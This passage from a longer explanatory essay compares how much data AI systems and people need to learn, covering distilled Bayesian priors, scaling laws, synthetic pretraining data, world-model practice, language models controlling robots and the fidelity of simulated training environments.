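Engineers can also decide what a network should expect and train it until it does. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried this with artificial languages in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. An artificial language is a set of strings that follow a rule, and one example consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They began with a Bayesian model, a program that gives every possible rule a probability before it sees any data, with higher probabilities for rules that have shorter descriptions. Such a program learns from very few examples, but it takes up to seven days to learn one artificial language and is too slow for real English.

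They transferred its preferences to a neural network through meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Each round had four steps:

1. Draw a language from the Bayesian model, which makes simple rules more likely.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings from that language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the starting weights of the original so that a new copy would have done better.

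After 25,000 rounds, the network had starting weights from which it could learn many such languages quickly. Like evolution, this process is an outer loop, but its updates are much better informed because the method calculates a useful change for every weight.

On 56 test languages, the network learned from about as few examples as the Bayesian model. An identical network with random starting weights needed roughly ten times as many.

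The benefit nearly disappeared on real English. In a preprint of the same title, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children. The perplexities were 19.67 with the prior and 19.75 without it, a difference of 0.4 per cent. The largest gain, an 11 per cent reduction in perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2, came when a small network had only a thirty-second of the text, about 270,000 words. The prior also helped with phrases that repeat a structure, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". Those resemble the repeating strings the network had first been trained on, so the prior seems to have helped most where English looked like the artificial languages.

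Other researchers doubt that the network acquired the Bayesian model's prior at all. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) calls it premature to conclude that it did. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that meta-learning only found favourable starting weights. A Bayesian learner weighs its preference for simple rules against the data throughout learning, but no such preference constrains the network once training begins. The network did well partly because training stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well's team continued to 55 passes, it increasingly memorised its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

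The original scoring considered only the 25 most common strings, which hid another weakness. Well and colleagues tested the network on a language in which every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. They checked whether it could predict when each string should end.

| Strings in training | Most As in a training string | Score on the 25 most common strings (maximum 1) | Most As for which it ended correctly |
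|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The network went beyond the strings it had seen, but training it on 10,000 times as many examples didn't make it count any further. The Bayesian model inferred the rule from 1,000 strings, so it can handle any number of As. A network of this design can represent counting, so the problem is what it learned.

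The dispute is partly about what counts as a prior, since favourable starting weights are one in the broad sense. But the criticism matters for any comparison with people, who keep learning for decades and would gain little from an inherited advantage that wore off after a few dozen passes through the data.

The method also requires someone to write down the prior first. McCoy and Griffiths could do that because their languages came from a short list of building blocks, such as "repeat this" and "either this or that". Nobody has a similar list for what a newborn brain expects.

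### Letting the starting point evolve

Finding a prior that nobody can write down requires a search. In evolutionary meta-learning, an engineer trains many networks, makes randomly altered copies of the ones that learned fastest, and then trains the copies. This method can change features that can't be adjusted continuously, such as the number of layers, but every candidate needs its own training run.

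Such searches have had modest results so far. *Complex computation from developmental priors* said in 2023 that nobody had yet used the evolution of neural networks to discover powerful designs systematically. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists an "evolutionary curriculum" among the ways neuroscience could make AI safer. This curriculum would retrace the challenges of natural evolution. The paper describes many of the ideas on its list as embryonic.

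*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulations by a team at Harvard's Kempner Institute. The simulated grid worlds have up to about a million squares and tens of thousands of agents, each controlled by a small neural network. The agents need food and water to survive and reproduce. They receive no rewards and learn nothing during their lives, so behaviour changes only through random mutations in their offspring.

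In worlds where food was far from water, agents with good sensors (such as a built-in compass) reliably evolved to travel back and forth between the two. In small worlds, useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then died out through bad luck, while larger populations could survive such setbacks.

So survival alone can produce behaviour that looks purposeful, even on a single graphics processor. But these agents inherit a finished circuit, like the mouse's escape response. None of them learn, so the experiment can't show evolution producing a better learner. Aaron Walsman, who leads the work, wants to know what it takes to evolve something like an octopus, and whether that would need a whole world or only a small, well-designed one. He says the project isn't meant as a new way to engineer AI in the near term.

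### How much of the gap these methods close

The best speed-up from cellular automata was 1.6-fold. V4-Pro's text is over 100,000 times a person's, and engineers would need about 25 improvements of that size, each multiplying the effect of the others, to close the gap. The tenfold saving on artificial languages mostly didn't carry over to English, and even if it had, a gap of more than 10,000-fold would have remained.

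The gains may not multiply, either. Detecting repetition helps a network predict both automata and repeating strings, so a network already trained on one might gain little from the other.

These experiments are small, and the priors they install are narrow. Still, they show that a useful prior can be compact and easy to produce, since a short program can generate endless automata. That fits the idea that a few megabytes of DNA could make a large difference to how a child learns. Engineers' main difficulty is that they don't know which prior to install.

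We also don't know how artificial patterns would affect a learner that gets only as much language as a child. Lee's models were then trained on at least 4 billion tokens of text, about 20 times as much as a person encounters by adulthood. A prior should matter more when there is less data to override it, so the benefit could be larger with only 200 million words. But a network might also need a lot of text before it can apply what it learned from grids to sentences. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that something like this happened in their larger networks, which gained little from the prior when they had little English to learn from.

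Extracting a cognitive core from a model already trained on trillions of tokens might work better, because pretraining has produced far broader abilities than these other methods. Later models could then start from the core and perhaps need much less text. But the core would exist only because an earlier model had trained on so much, so it is debatable whether the later models would be learning from little data. BabyLM's organisers faced the same question about distillation.

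## Would bigger models, reused data or imagined practice close the gap?

Larger networks need less data than smaller ones to reach the same level of skill, and the human brain is larger than any network so far. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 5 trillion parameters of the leading models. He thinks this difference in size doesn't explain why people learn from so few words, and that a network about 20 times as big still wouldn't match their efficiency. He bases his argument on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data.

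### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that this formula described the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A model that gives the right token a 50 per cent probability has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 100 per cent has a loss of zero. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

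The other five letters are constants. *E* is the loss even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those two terms shrink as the network and the data grow.

The original constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours of dots in a published graph and repeated the fit. Hoffmann's team had used a fitting program that stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed. The corrected law is:

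*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*<sup>0.348</sup> + 2085/*D*<sup>0.366</sup>

The computing needed for training is proportional to *N* × *D*, so a larger network has to train on less text if the amount of computing is fixed. The best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It performed better than Gopher, which took the same amount of computing to train but had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion training tokens.

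### What an infinitely large network would save

Patel's argument starts from a compute-optimal model, meaning one with the lowest loss possible for the computing spent on it. Making this model 1 per cent larger and its data 1 per cent smaller leaves the loss almost unchanged, because otherwise one of the two changes would have been worth making already. The size term falls by α per cent of its value and the data term rises by β per cent of its value, so these amounts must be equal:

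α × *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are 1 + β/α times the data term. An infinitely large network has no size term. Its data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before its loss is as high as the original model's. Since the data term is proportional to 1/*D*<sup>β</sup>, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of:

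(1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

This is 8.5 with Hoffmann's constants (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) and 7.1 with the corrected ones. Patel puts it at about ten. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large network would need 4.6 trillion tokens to match a compute-optimal model trained on 33 trillion, as many as V4-Pro. That is still 23,000 times a person's 200 million words. With only 200 million tokens, the infinitely large network would do no better than a compute-optimal model with about 50 million parameters and 1.4 billion tokens.

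The saving is larger if the original model wasn't compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for training compute. Companies often train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained in this sense. The table uses the corrected constants to show how much less data a larger network would need for the same loss.

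| Increase in parameters | Data saved, starting from a compute-optimal model | Data saved, starting from a model with 100 times the optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 44 times |
| 20 times (Patel's figure for the brain) | 4.1 times | 62 times |
| 100 times | 5.3 times | 98 times |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 times | 130 times |
| Infinite | 7.1 times | 160 times |

Patel's tenfold limit is therefore too low for heavily overtrained models. But even 160-fold is far less than the gap between people and machines, and going back to a compute-optimal model accounts for a factor of 23 of that 160.

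Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. The saving would still be finite, but it could be large. If both exponents were 0.1, for example, an infinitely large network would need about a thousand times less data. His conclusion therefore depends on the measured exponents, which describe one way of training one kind of network.

### Does the law apply to a brain?

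The brain is far outside the range of these experiments. A compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, while a person has 500,000 synapses for every word they encounter by adulthood. Even if we count 100 billion tokens of sensory experience, a person still has 1,000 synapses per token.

The formula is already unreliable at about 2.5 parameters per token. The five runs with the least data for their size had losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of models trained with similar amounts of computing. Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain these results and left the runs out of their main fit. Such high losses don't support the idea that very large networks learn well from little data.

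A synapse may also do more than a parameter. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate one detailed simulation of a neuron from the cortex. That could mean the brain is effectively much larger than its synapse count suggests. But some of what the network imitated may be irrelevant to thinking. Byrnes compares this to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to model accurately even though a computer uses it only as an on-off switch. Even a larger brain wouldn't support the argument from size if the law holds, because the limit of 7.1 already assumes infinitely many parameters.

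So size could explain the brain's efficiency only if large networks trained on little data can follow a different law. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern suggests how this might happen. A network with far more parameters than it seems to need would be trained on a small, varied and carefully filtered set of data. A very high learning rate would make each training step change the weights a lot, which would keep knocking the network out of any solution that works only with very exact weights. Gwern hopes the network would end up with a solution that tolerates changes to its weights and also generalises well to new situations.

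Gwern expects a network like this to perform poorly until late in training and to memorise little of its data. People also remember almost nothing from their first years, and an article about this prompted the proposal. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" but suggests testing it by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, and then trying them on arithmetic problems and pictures altered to fool neural networks.

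Differences between real brains fit the proposal only loosely. Gwern points out that brain volume has a surprisingly small effect on people's intelligence, and that chimpanzees, whose brains are less than a third the size of ours, can seem as ingenious as some people. This could support the proposal's assumption that brains have many more synapses than they need. But a small effect would also follow from the Chinchilla law, because a network that already has very many parameters for its data gains almost nothing from adding more.

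Byrnes doesn't believe that the brain is like an enormous language model that learns efficiently because of its size, though he accepts that it could be in principle. One of his reasons is that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

### Getting more out of the same text

Hoffmann's models were trained on each piece of text only once, so the *D* in the law doesn't distinguish the amount of different text from the total amount trained on, counting repeats. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), up to four passes over the same text improve a model almost as much as the same quantity of new text would, which reduces the amount of different text needed by a factor of nearly four. Companies have had little reason to repeat text, because training on new text costs no more as long as it is plentiful.

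With more passes, the model increasingly memorises its text instead of learning patterns that help with new text. Engineers can counteract this with regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting its examples too closely. One common form, weight decay, steadily shrinks the weights towards zero, so only patterns that the data keep reinforcing stay strong.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tried to get a network to learn as much as possible from 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a person gets by adulthood. They assumed unlimited computing and used a network with 300 million parameters, 30 times the compute-optimal size for so little text. With the number of passes through the text and the weight decay carefully tuned, its loss on new web text was 3.55.

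Next they had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each of the 164,000 documents 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. Training on both the originals and the rewrites reduced the loss to 3.41. Without the rewrites, the network would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to reach that loss.

The order of the text also mattered. Instead of shuffling the rewrites, the researchers joined all 32 versions of a document into one long "megadoc" with the original at the end, which worked as well as having 1.64 times as much real text. They suspect that the original works best at the end because it contains more detail than the rewrites, so the network has to learn to fill in what they left out. The best method, splitting each original into pieces and inserting explanations of how each piece leads to the next, worked as well as having 1.80 times as much real text. The advantage of megadocs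 over ordinary rewrites was still growing at 32 versions.

The extra 0.8 is worth 160 million tokens of real text, and Llama wrote about 2.2 billion tokens of explanations to produce it. Llama itself had been trained on 15 trillion tokens. Some of the benefit may come from what Llama learned from those tokens, although Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that isn't the whole explanation. They expect that a model trained on the same text could eventually do the rewriting, but 200 million tokens weren't enough to train one that could.

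Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids most of this problem. It pairs related documents within the training text, trains a model to write one of each pair from the other, and uses that model to write new documents. An outside model only helps to find the pairs. The idea is that two articles about the same battle, for example, have something in common that a network can miss if it reads them separately.

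Yang's team tested this on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters that processed up to a trillion tokens. On general-knowledge questions, the method gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given. Each further document helps less than the one before, so the first 60 per cent of the improvement takes less than 60 per cent of the extra text. If scores rise by the same amount each time the text doubles, it takes about six times as much text as the models started with.

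Choosing better text helps too. Patel and Han trained small models using the best public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the computing needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If a model and its text shrink in proportion, 12 times less computing means about 3.5 times less text. The tests were fairly easy, and Patel and Han think larger models may benefit less because they have enough capacity to learn even from poor text.

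A company that keeps only its best documents has less text to train on, so it has to repeat that text dozens of times. Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

Multiplying the largest savings gives a generous estimate of their combined effect. A factor of seven for an infinitely large network, four for repetition and six for synthetic documents gives about 170. The real total would probably be lower, since rewriting a document and reading it four times have some of the same benefit. The gap is much larger than that, as V4-Pro's training text is over 100,000 times as large as a person's.

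### Practising in imagination

A chess player can learn that a move loses the queen by thinking it through instead of playing it. Programs can do something similar with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each possible action. The program learns this model from real experience, then uses it to plan or to practise on simulated events. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning.

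EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learned 26 Atari video games from about two hours of play each. Before acting, it picks a few possible actions, predicts what would follow from each, and focuses its search on the promising ones. It also revisits old experience as its world model improves, to learn more from earlier play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline is 1, its median score was 1.29 and its average was 2.43.

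Results varied widely around this average. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, and in Asterix it scored 62,000 against the human score of 8,500. But in Private Eye, a detective game in which the player must explore for a long time before scoring, it got 100 against about 70,000. A world model doesn't help much with finding a first reward, because the program hasn't yet found anything to plan for, whereas a person can guess what a detective should look for.

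Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game. The task takes thousands of decisions in a row. Its world model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and the program then practised entirely inside that model. It did much better than earlier programs that had imitated 100 times as much recorded play. The world model learned most of what it could about the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements.

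Both programs need less real experience because they do more computing for each hour of it. They train a world model, then run it repeatedly. This is worthwhile when real experience is scarce or expensive, provided that what a program learns in its imagined world also works in the real one.

Language models have had less need for imagined practice. Much of their reinforcement learning is on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer with less computation and more accurately than a world model could predict the result. Imagined practice would help most with tasks such as running a business, where feedback is slow, but nobody has demonstrated a world model broad enough for that.

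Imagined practice hasn't closed the gap in driving, where it is already common. Waymo and Tesla both train their systems in learned simulations that generate what a car's sensors would record, and they still use far more real driving than a teenager does. The size of the network could be part of the reason. The network that steers has to fit in the car, even though the simulation can run in a data centre. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, 3,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. If driving follows something like the Chinchilla law, the small size of such a network adds a lot of error that no amount of data can remove.

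It is also unclear whether imagined practice explains why people learn efficiently. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which by his count played 40 million games against itself. If a later program learned the rules from only 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important, because a person playing chess in their head isn't learning much from anything else at the time. Even at one game a minute, imagining 40 million games would take 76 years without sleep. For this to explain their efficiency, people would have to imagine much faster than that without being aware of it. One of Byrnes's readers thinks this is possible, but Byrnes doesn't.

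### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

The loss of new models has fallen faster than before, as it should have if companies had found a way to learn much more from the same text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The first model to produce a stream of important mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76.

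Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Under the Chinchilla law, we would expect the opposite. Each time both the model and its data become ten times larger, the avoidable part of the loss falls by a little more than half, so steady growth should produce smaller and smaller improvements. Something must have changed, but it could be the amount of computing, the quality of the text or the training method. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent the automation of research. It doesn't say how many tokens any of the models were trained on.

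We can't work out from the loss alone how much more data the old methods would have needed, because nobody knows the value of *E* for this code. OpenAI expects to reach 0.68, so *E* is presumably lower than that. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 by scaling alone would take about 3.5 times as much data if *E* is 0.5 and about ten times as much if it is 0.65, along with a correspondingly larger model. Both figures assume that the exponent for ordinary text also applies to OpenAI's code.

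Knowing how much computing a company used wouldn't tell us how much data it trained on either. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That limit is enough to train a compute-optimal model on 18 trillion tokens, or a model with 100 billion parameters on 170 trillion.

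The acceleration could also be partly a measurement error. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with older models. But that change came well before 2026, so it can't have caused the later acceleration. Microsoft has since measured one of its models on the same code and got 0.819, close to the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

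Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes recent models capable. Anthropic's chief scientist points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but IT之家 reports scores of 127 and 149 on a broad index of capabilities. Much of that difference came from practice on problems with checkable answers, which requires a supply of suitable problems but no additional human writing to imitate.

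OpenAI thinks AI could produce rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. To find out whether such advances reduce the need for text, outside researchers would need to know each model's loss, how many distinct tokens it trained on, and how many times it went through them.

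## How closely must training data resemble the real world?

Dreamer 4 could practise entirely inside its learned model of Minecraft because the model was accurate enough for the skills it learned there to work in the actual game. Kitchens and streets are much harder to model, and it isn't obvious how accurate training data about them has to be.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides data shortages into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity and coverage mean the same as amount and coverage in the bird-photograph examples. Quality is how well the data demonstrate a skill. For instance, an expert's solutions have higher quality than a student's.

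Fidelity is different from quantity, quality and coverage. Suppose a company trains a robot to wash dishes in a simulated kitchen, using a million sessions, expert demonstrations and every kind of dish. If wet glasses in the simulation are as easy to grip as dry ones, the robot will drop real wet ones, and another million sessions won't help. A film of a clumsy beginner in a real kitchen, by contrast, has high fidelity but low quality.

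### What each kind of data records

Opening a stuck jar shows what four common kinds of data keep and lose.

| Kind of data | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Run the lid under hot water, then turn it anticlockwise", perhaps with the reason | How hard to grip, and what a good grip looks like |
| Video | How the hands move and when the lid gives way | The force used, and anything nobody filmed |
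| Recorded actions | Each movement and what the camera showed next | What a different movement would have done |
| Live interaction | The result of whatever the learner tries | Anything the learner doesn't try, which may be a lot if attempts are slow or break jars |

Recorded actions often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely. A skilled operator seldom makes the mistakes a beginner makes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. If the robot later grips the lid too far to one side, its camera shows a view unlike anything it trained on. A robot that practises for itself makes its own mistakes and can learn to correct them.

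Missing information matters less when another source supplies it. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes visiting the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots insert keys and spread peanut butter using only cameras, though he had expected both tasks to need force sensors. Force often has visible effects. Peanut butter flattens under a knife, and a badly aimed key stops moving. With enough demonstrations, a network can apparently learn to use these signs.

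Recorded actions are much scarcer than text. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) puts the supply at about 10<sup>9</sup> samples, compared with 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of internet text, but doesn't explain where the first figure comes from. Each sample consists of an observation, an action and the next observation, so it can hold far more information than a token. If each observation is a picture worth 250 tokens, as assumed earlier, a sample holds about 500 and the gap shrinks from 10,000-fold to 20-fold. This understates the gap, because two successive pictures are usually almost the same.

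The supply is also growing quickly. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* describes Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February 2026 that has collected over a million hours of real-world data. At one sample a second, that is 3.6 billion samples, more than Dubois's estimate for the whole field. Maniformer pays people about $12 for each usable hour of housework they do with its hand-held grippers. Collecting 10<sup>13</sup> samples at this price would cost about $33 billion and require 1.4 million people to work full-time for a year.

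Developers may not need that many recorded actions, since Dreamer 4 worked even though only a small part of its training video had them. Dubois describes a cruder method, which treats every change between two frames as an action. This lets developers use far more video, but the method can't distinguish a cup that someone pushed from one that slid by itself.

### How far text can go

Text can replace a lot of experience because its writers have already picked out what matters. "Cast iron rusts if you leave it wet" summarizes many people's experience of ruining pans and identifies the cause. A camera in their kitchens would have recorded the pans along with thousands of irrelevant details.

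Networks can also infer some facts about the world that their training text describes. Dubois cites an experiment in which a network saw only lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could then read the state of the whole board from the network's internal activity with over 99 per cent accuracy. Llama 2, which trained on ordinary text, developed internal representations of where places are and when things happened. Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves determine the position exactly, whereas a text such as a recipe leaves out many details of the kitchen.

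The case for acting is that a learner often can't tell causes from coincidences just by watching. A barometer falls before a storm. Someone who has only watched barometers can't be sure that the falling needle doesn't cause the storm, but they could find out by pushing the needle down. Once somebody has tried this, others can read the answer in a book. Acting is therefore most valuable when nobody has written the answer down, which includes most questions about the learner's own body. For example, no manual can tell a particular cyclist how far to lean at a particular moment.

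Yann LeCun goes further and claims that predicting tokens can't produce the understanding of the world that planning requires. Dubois replies that tokens are only a language model's inputs and outputs, and that the Othello network's knowledge of the board was in its internal activity. But Dubois agrees that current language models can't yet plan physical actions and adjust them as the results come in, and expects that learning to do so will require data showing which action caused which change.

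Having language models control robots is one way to test this, because the models have learned mostly from text. The test is imperfect because, as *Robot-Use Agents* notes, these models now handle other kinds of data too, and outsiders don't know how much of their training involved robots.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor belt, and all nine models got full marks for navigating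 a warehouse.

Grasping went much worse. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes. Every time a robot put a box on a shelf, it had squeezed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. A separate controller also handled balance, the hardest physical skill, for the models.

An earlier study, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), shows how much that help matters. Models controlled several robots, either directly or through a network already trained to move the joints. No model controlling the same kind of humanoid directly ever got it to stand up from the floor. The best model controlling a robot arm directly completed 5.5 per cent of simulated kitchen tasks. Slow reactions don't explain these failures, because the researchers paused the simulation while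 each model was thinking.

Berman and colleagues also found signs that interaction and text complement each other. In two simple tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a pinball in the air, successive models mostly did about equally well on their first attempt, but the newer ones improved much more on later attempts. More training on text and code seems to have made them better at using feedback, though they still needed it to improve.

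Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looks at RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. The original GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised robot models, which learn from recorded actions, were more precise but did worse when the wording or meaning of a task changed. We would expect this pattern if text preserves meaning well and physical contact badly.

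How well a model performs also depends on the body it controls. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a test published on 28 November 2026 that has models carry out whole jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. Claude Fable 5.2 finished 5 of the 16 jobs when controlling a pair of grippers that could float anywhere, but none of the nine models finished any when controlling a simulated robot with two jointed arms.

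These failures may not be permanent. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks results on many robot tests, and by November general language models held the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but over the next three months the leading model's odds of success on them rose 21-fold. Some of the remaining weakness comes from the software that connects the model to the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment with real robot arms in which better control software raised Astra's success at standing up three bottles from five attempts in ten to all ten, with no change to the model.

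### From a simulated street to a real one

Simulation lets a learner act and see the results without causing real damage, but what it learns has to transfer to the real world. In Waymo's learned simulator, for example, the driving network can brake late, crash and try again.

Some errors in such a simulator are harmless. If the trees are the wrong species, the car will probably drive just as well. An error in how well the tyres grip is more dangerous, even if every image looks perfect. The distance a car needs to stop is

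*d* = *v*<sup>2</sup> / (2μ*g*)

where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the grip between tyres and road. At 45 miles an hour, a car on a dry road with μ = 0.7 stops in about 29 metres. On a wet road with μ = 0.4 it needs 51 metres. A network that had practised only with the dry value would brake 29 metres from a stopped lorry and hit it at about 30 miles an hour.

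Engineers can reduce this risk by varying whatever they are unsure of. If μ changes from one simulated drive to the next, no single braking distance works every time, and the network has to learn to judge the grip or leave a margin. Varying features helps only if someone thinks to vary the right ones. Understanding Robots describes how Fetch Robotics tested warehouse robots in a simulation where workers always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this small difference greatly affected the performance of the robots' software. Pedestrians and other drivers cause the same problem in a simulated street, because their behaviour is harder to simulate accurately than the road surface.

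Where the cars have recorded plenty of driving, engineers can compare a learned simulator's predictions with what really happened. The simulator may also generate a street under a foot of water, which adds coverage, but if no car has driven through one, the engineers have no recording to check it against.

The best evidence that simulated practice can help in a real workplace comes from factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a Google DeepMind model that controls robots using camera images and spoken or written instructions. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that another Google model turned camera recordings of real scenes into thousands of simulated trials, which the developers combined with real demonstrations. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots then picked loose parts out of bins and arranged them in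 trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96 per cent of the time.

This setting favours simulation because the same parts come back every day and the simulation can start from a recording of the actual scene. The result doesn't show how well simulation would have worked without the real demonstrations. One failure in 25 is also a lot on a production line. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at the company, expects the last 4 per cent to be difficult. Parada says developers must choose between the highest accuracy on particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones.

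### Does a learning algorithm transfer better than a trained network?

All these systems are trained networks, and Forethought accepts that trained networks often fail outside the world they trained in. But it argues that learning algorithms transfer more widely. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network to master either game. The transformer was designed for processing language and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna and also works for string theory.

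If Forethought is right, fidelity matters much less than the robot results suggest. Engineers could use cheap digital worlds to search for an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a child, then give it a modest amount of real data. They wouldn't need anything like a faithful copy of the world our ancestors evolved in.

AlphaZero shows that one algorithm can learn two games, but both have exact rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. It also needed an enormous number of practice games, so its success doesn't show that an algorithm that learns from little data in one environment will do so in another.

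Transformers can handle data from the physical world as well as text, but not very efficiently. Dubois notes that they process pictures by cutting them into patches and treating each patch as a token, and considers it an open problem whether the design suits smooth, continuous change. Networks with built-in assumptions about pictures also outperformed transformers in the chick experiments.

Of the three examples, only the human brain learns efficiently in its new surroundings. Evolution shaped it in the physical world, at full fidelity, and people later applied it to symbols. Forethought's argument depends on an algorithm going in the opposite direction, from symbols to the physical world.

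Efficiency may also transfer less well than the ability to learn at all, because a learner that needs few examples depends on a strong prior, which may suit only the worlds that produced it. McCoy and Griffiths' prior, for example, helped far more with artificial languages than with real English, although Lee's cellular automata sped up learning from text. Both experiments changed a network's starting weights, not its learning algorithm, so they test Forethought's claim only indirectly.

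Forethought's best reply is that companies, unlike evolution, can measure transfer. They could develop an algorithm on mathematics and programming, try it on the video game World of Warcraft, accounting software and a few real-world jobs, and keep changing it until it learned all of them quickly. That would be much better evidence than any of the three examples. But all digital tasks share certain conditions. A computer can restart them exactly, nothing wears out, and a failed attempt does almost no harm. An algorithm could come to depend on these conditions without anyone noticing until it reached the real-world jobs, which are the slowest part of the test to run.

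### Are good training environments the bottleneck?

Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, doubts that most training environments would produce general intelligence, however good the algorithm. He contrasts the "easy paths" hypothesis, that many environments would lead a learner to general intelligence, with the "hard paths" hypothesis, that few would and that in the rest the learner would develop only narrow skills.

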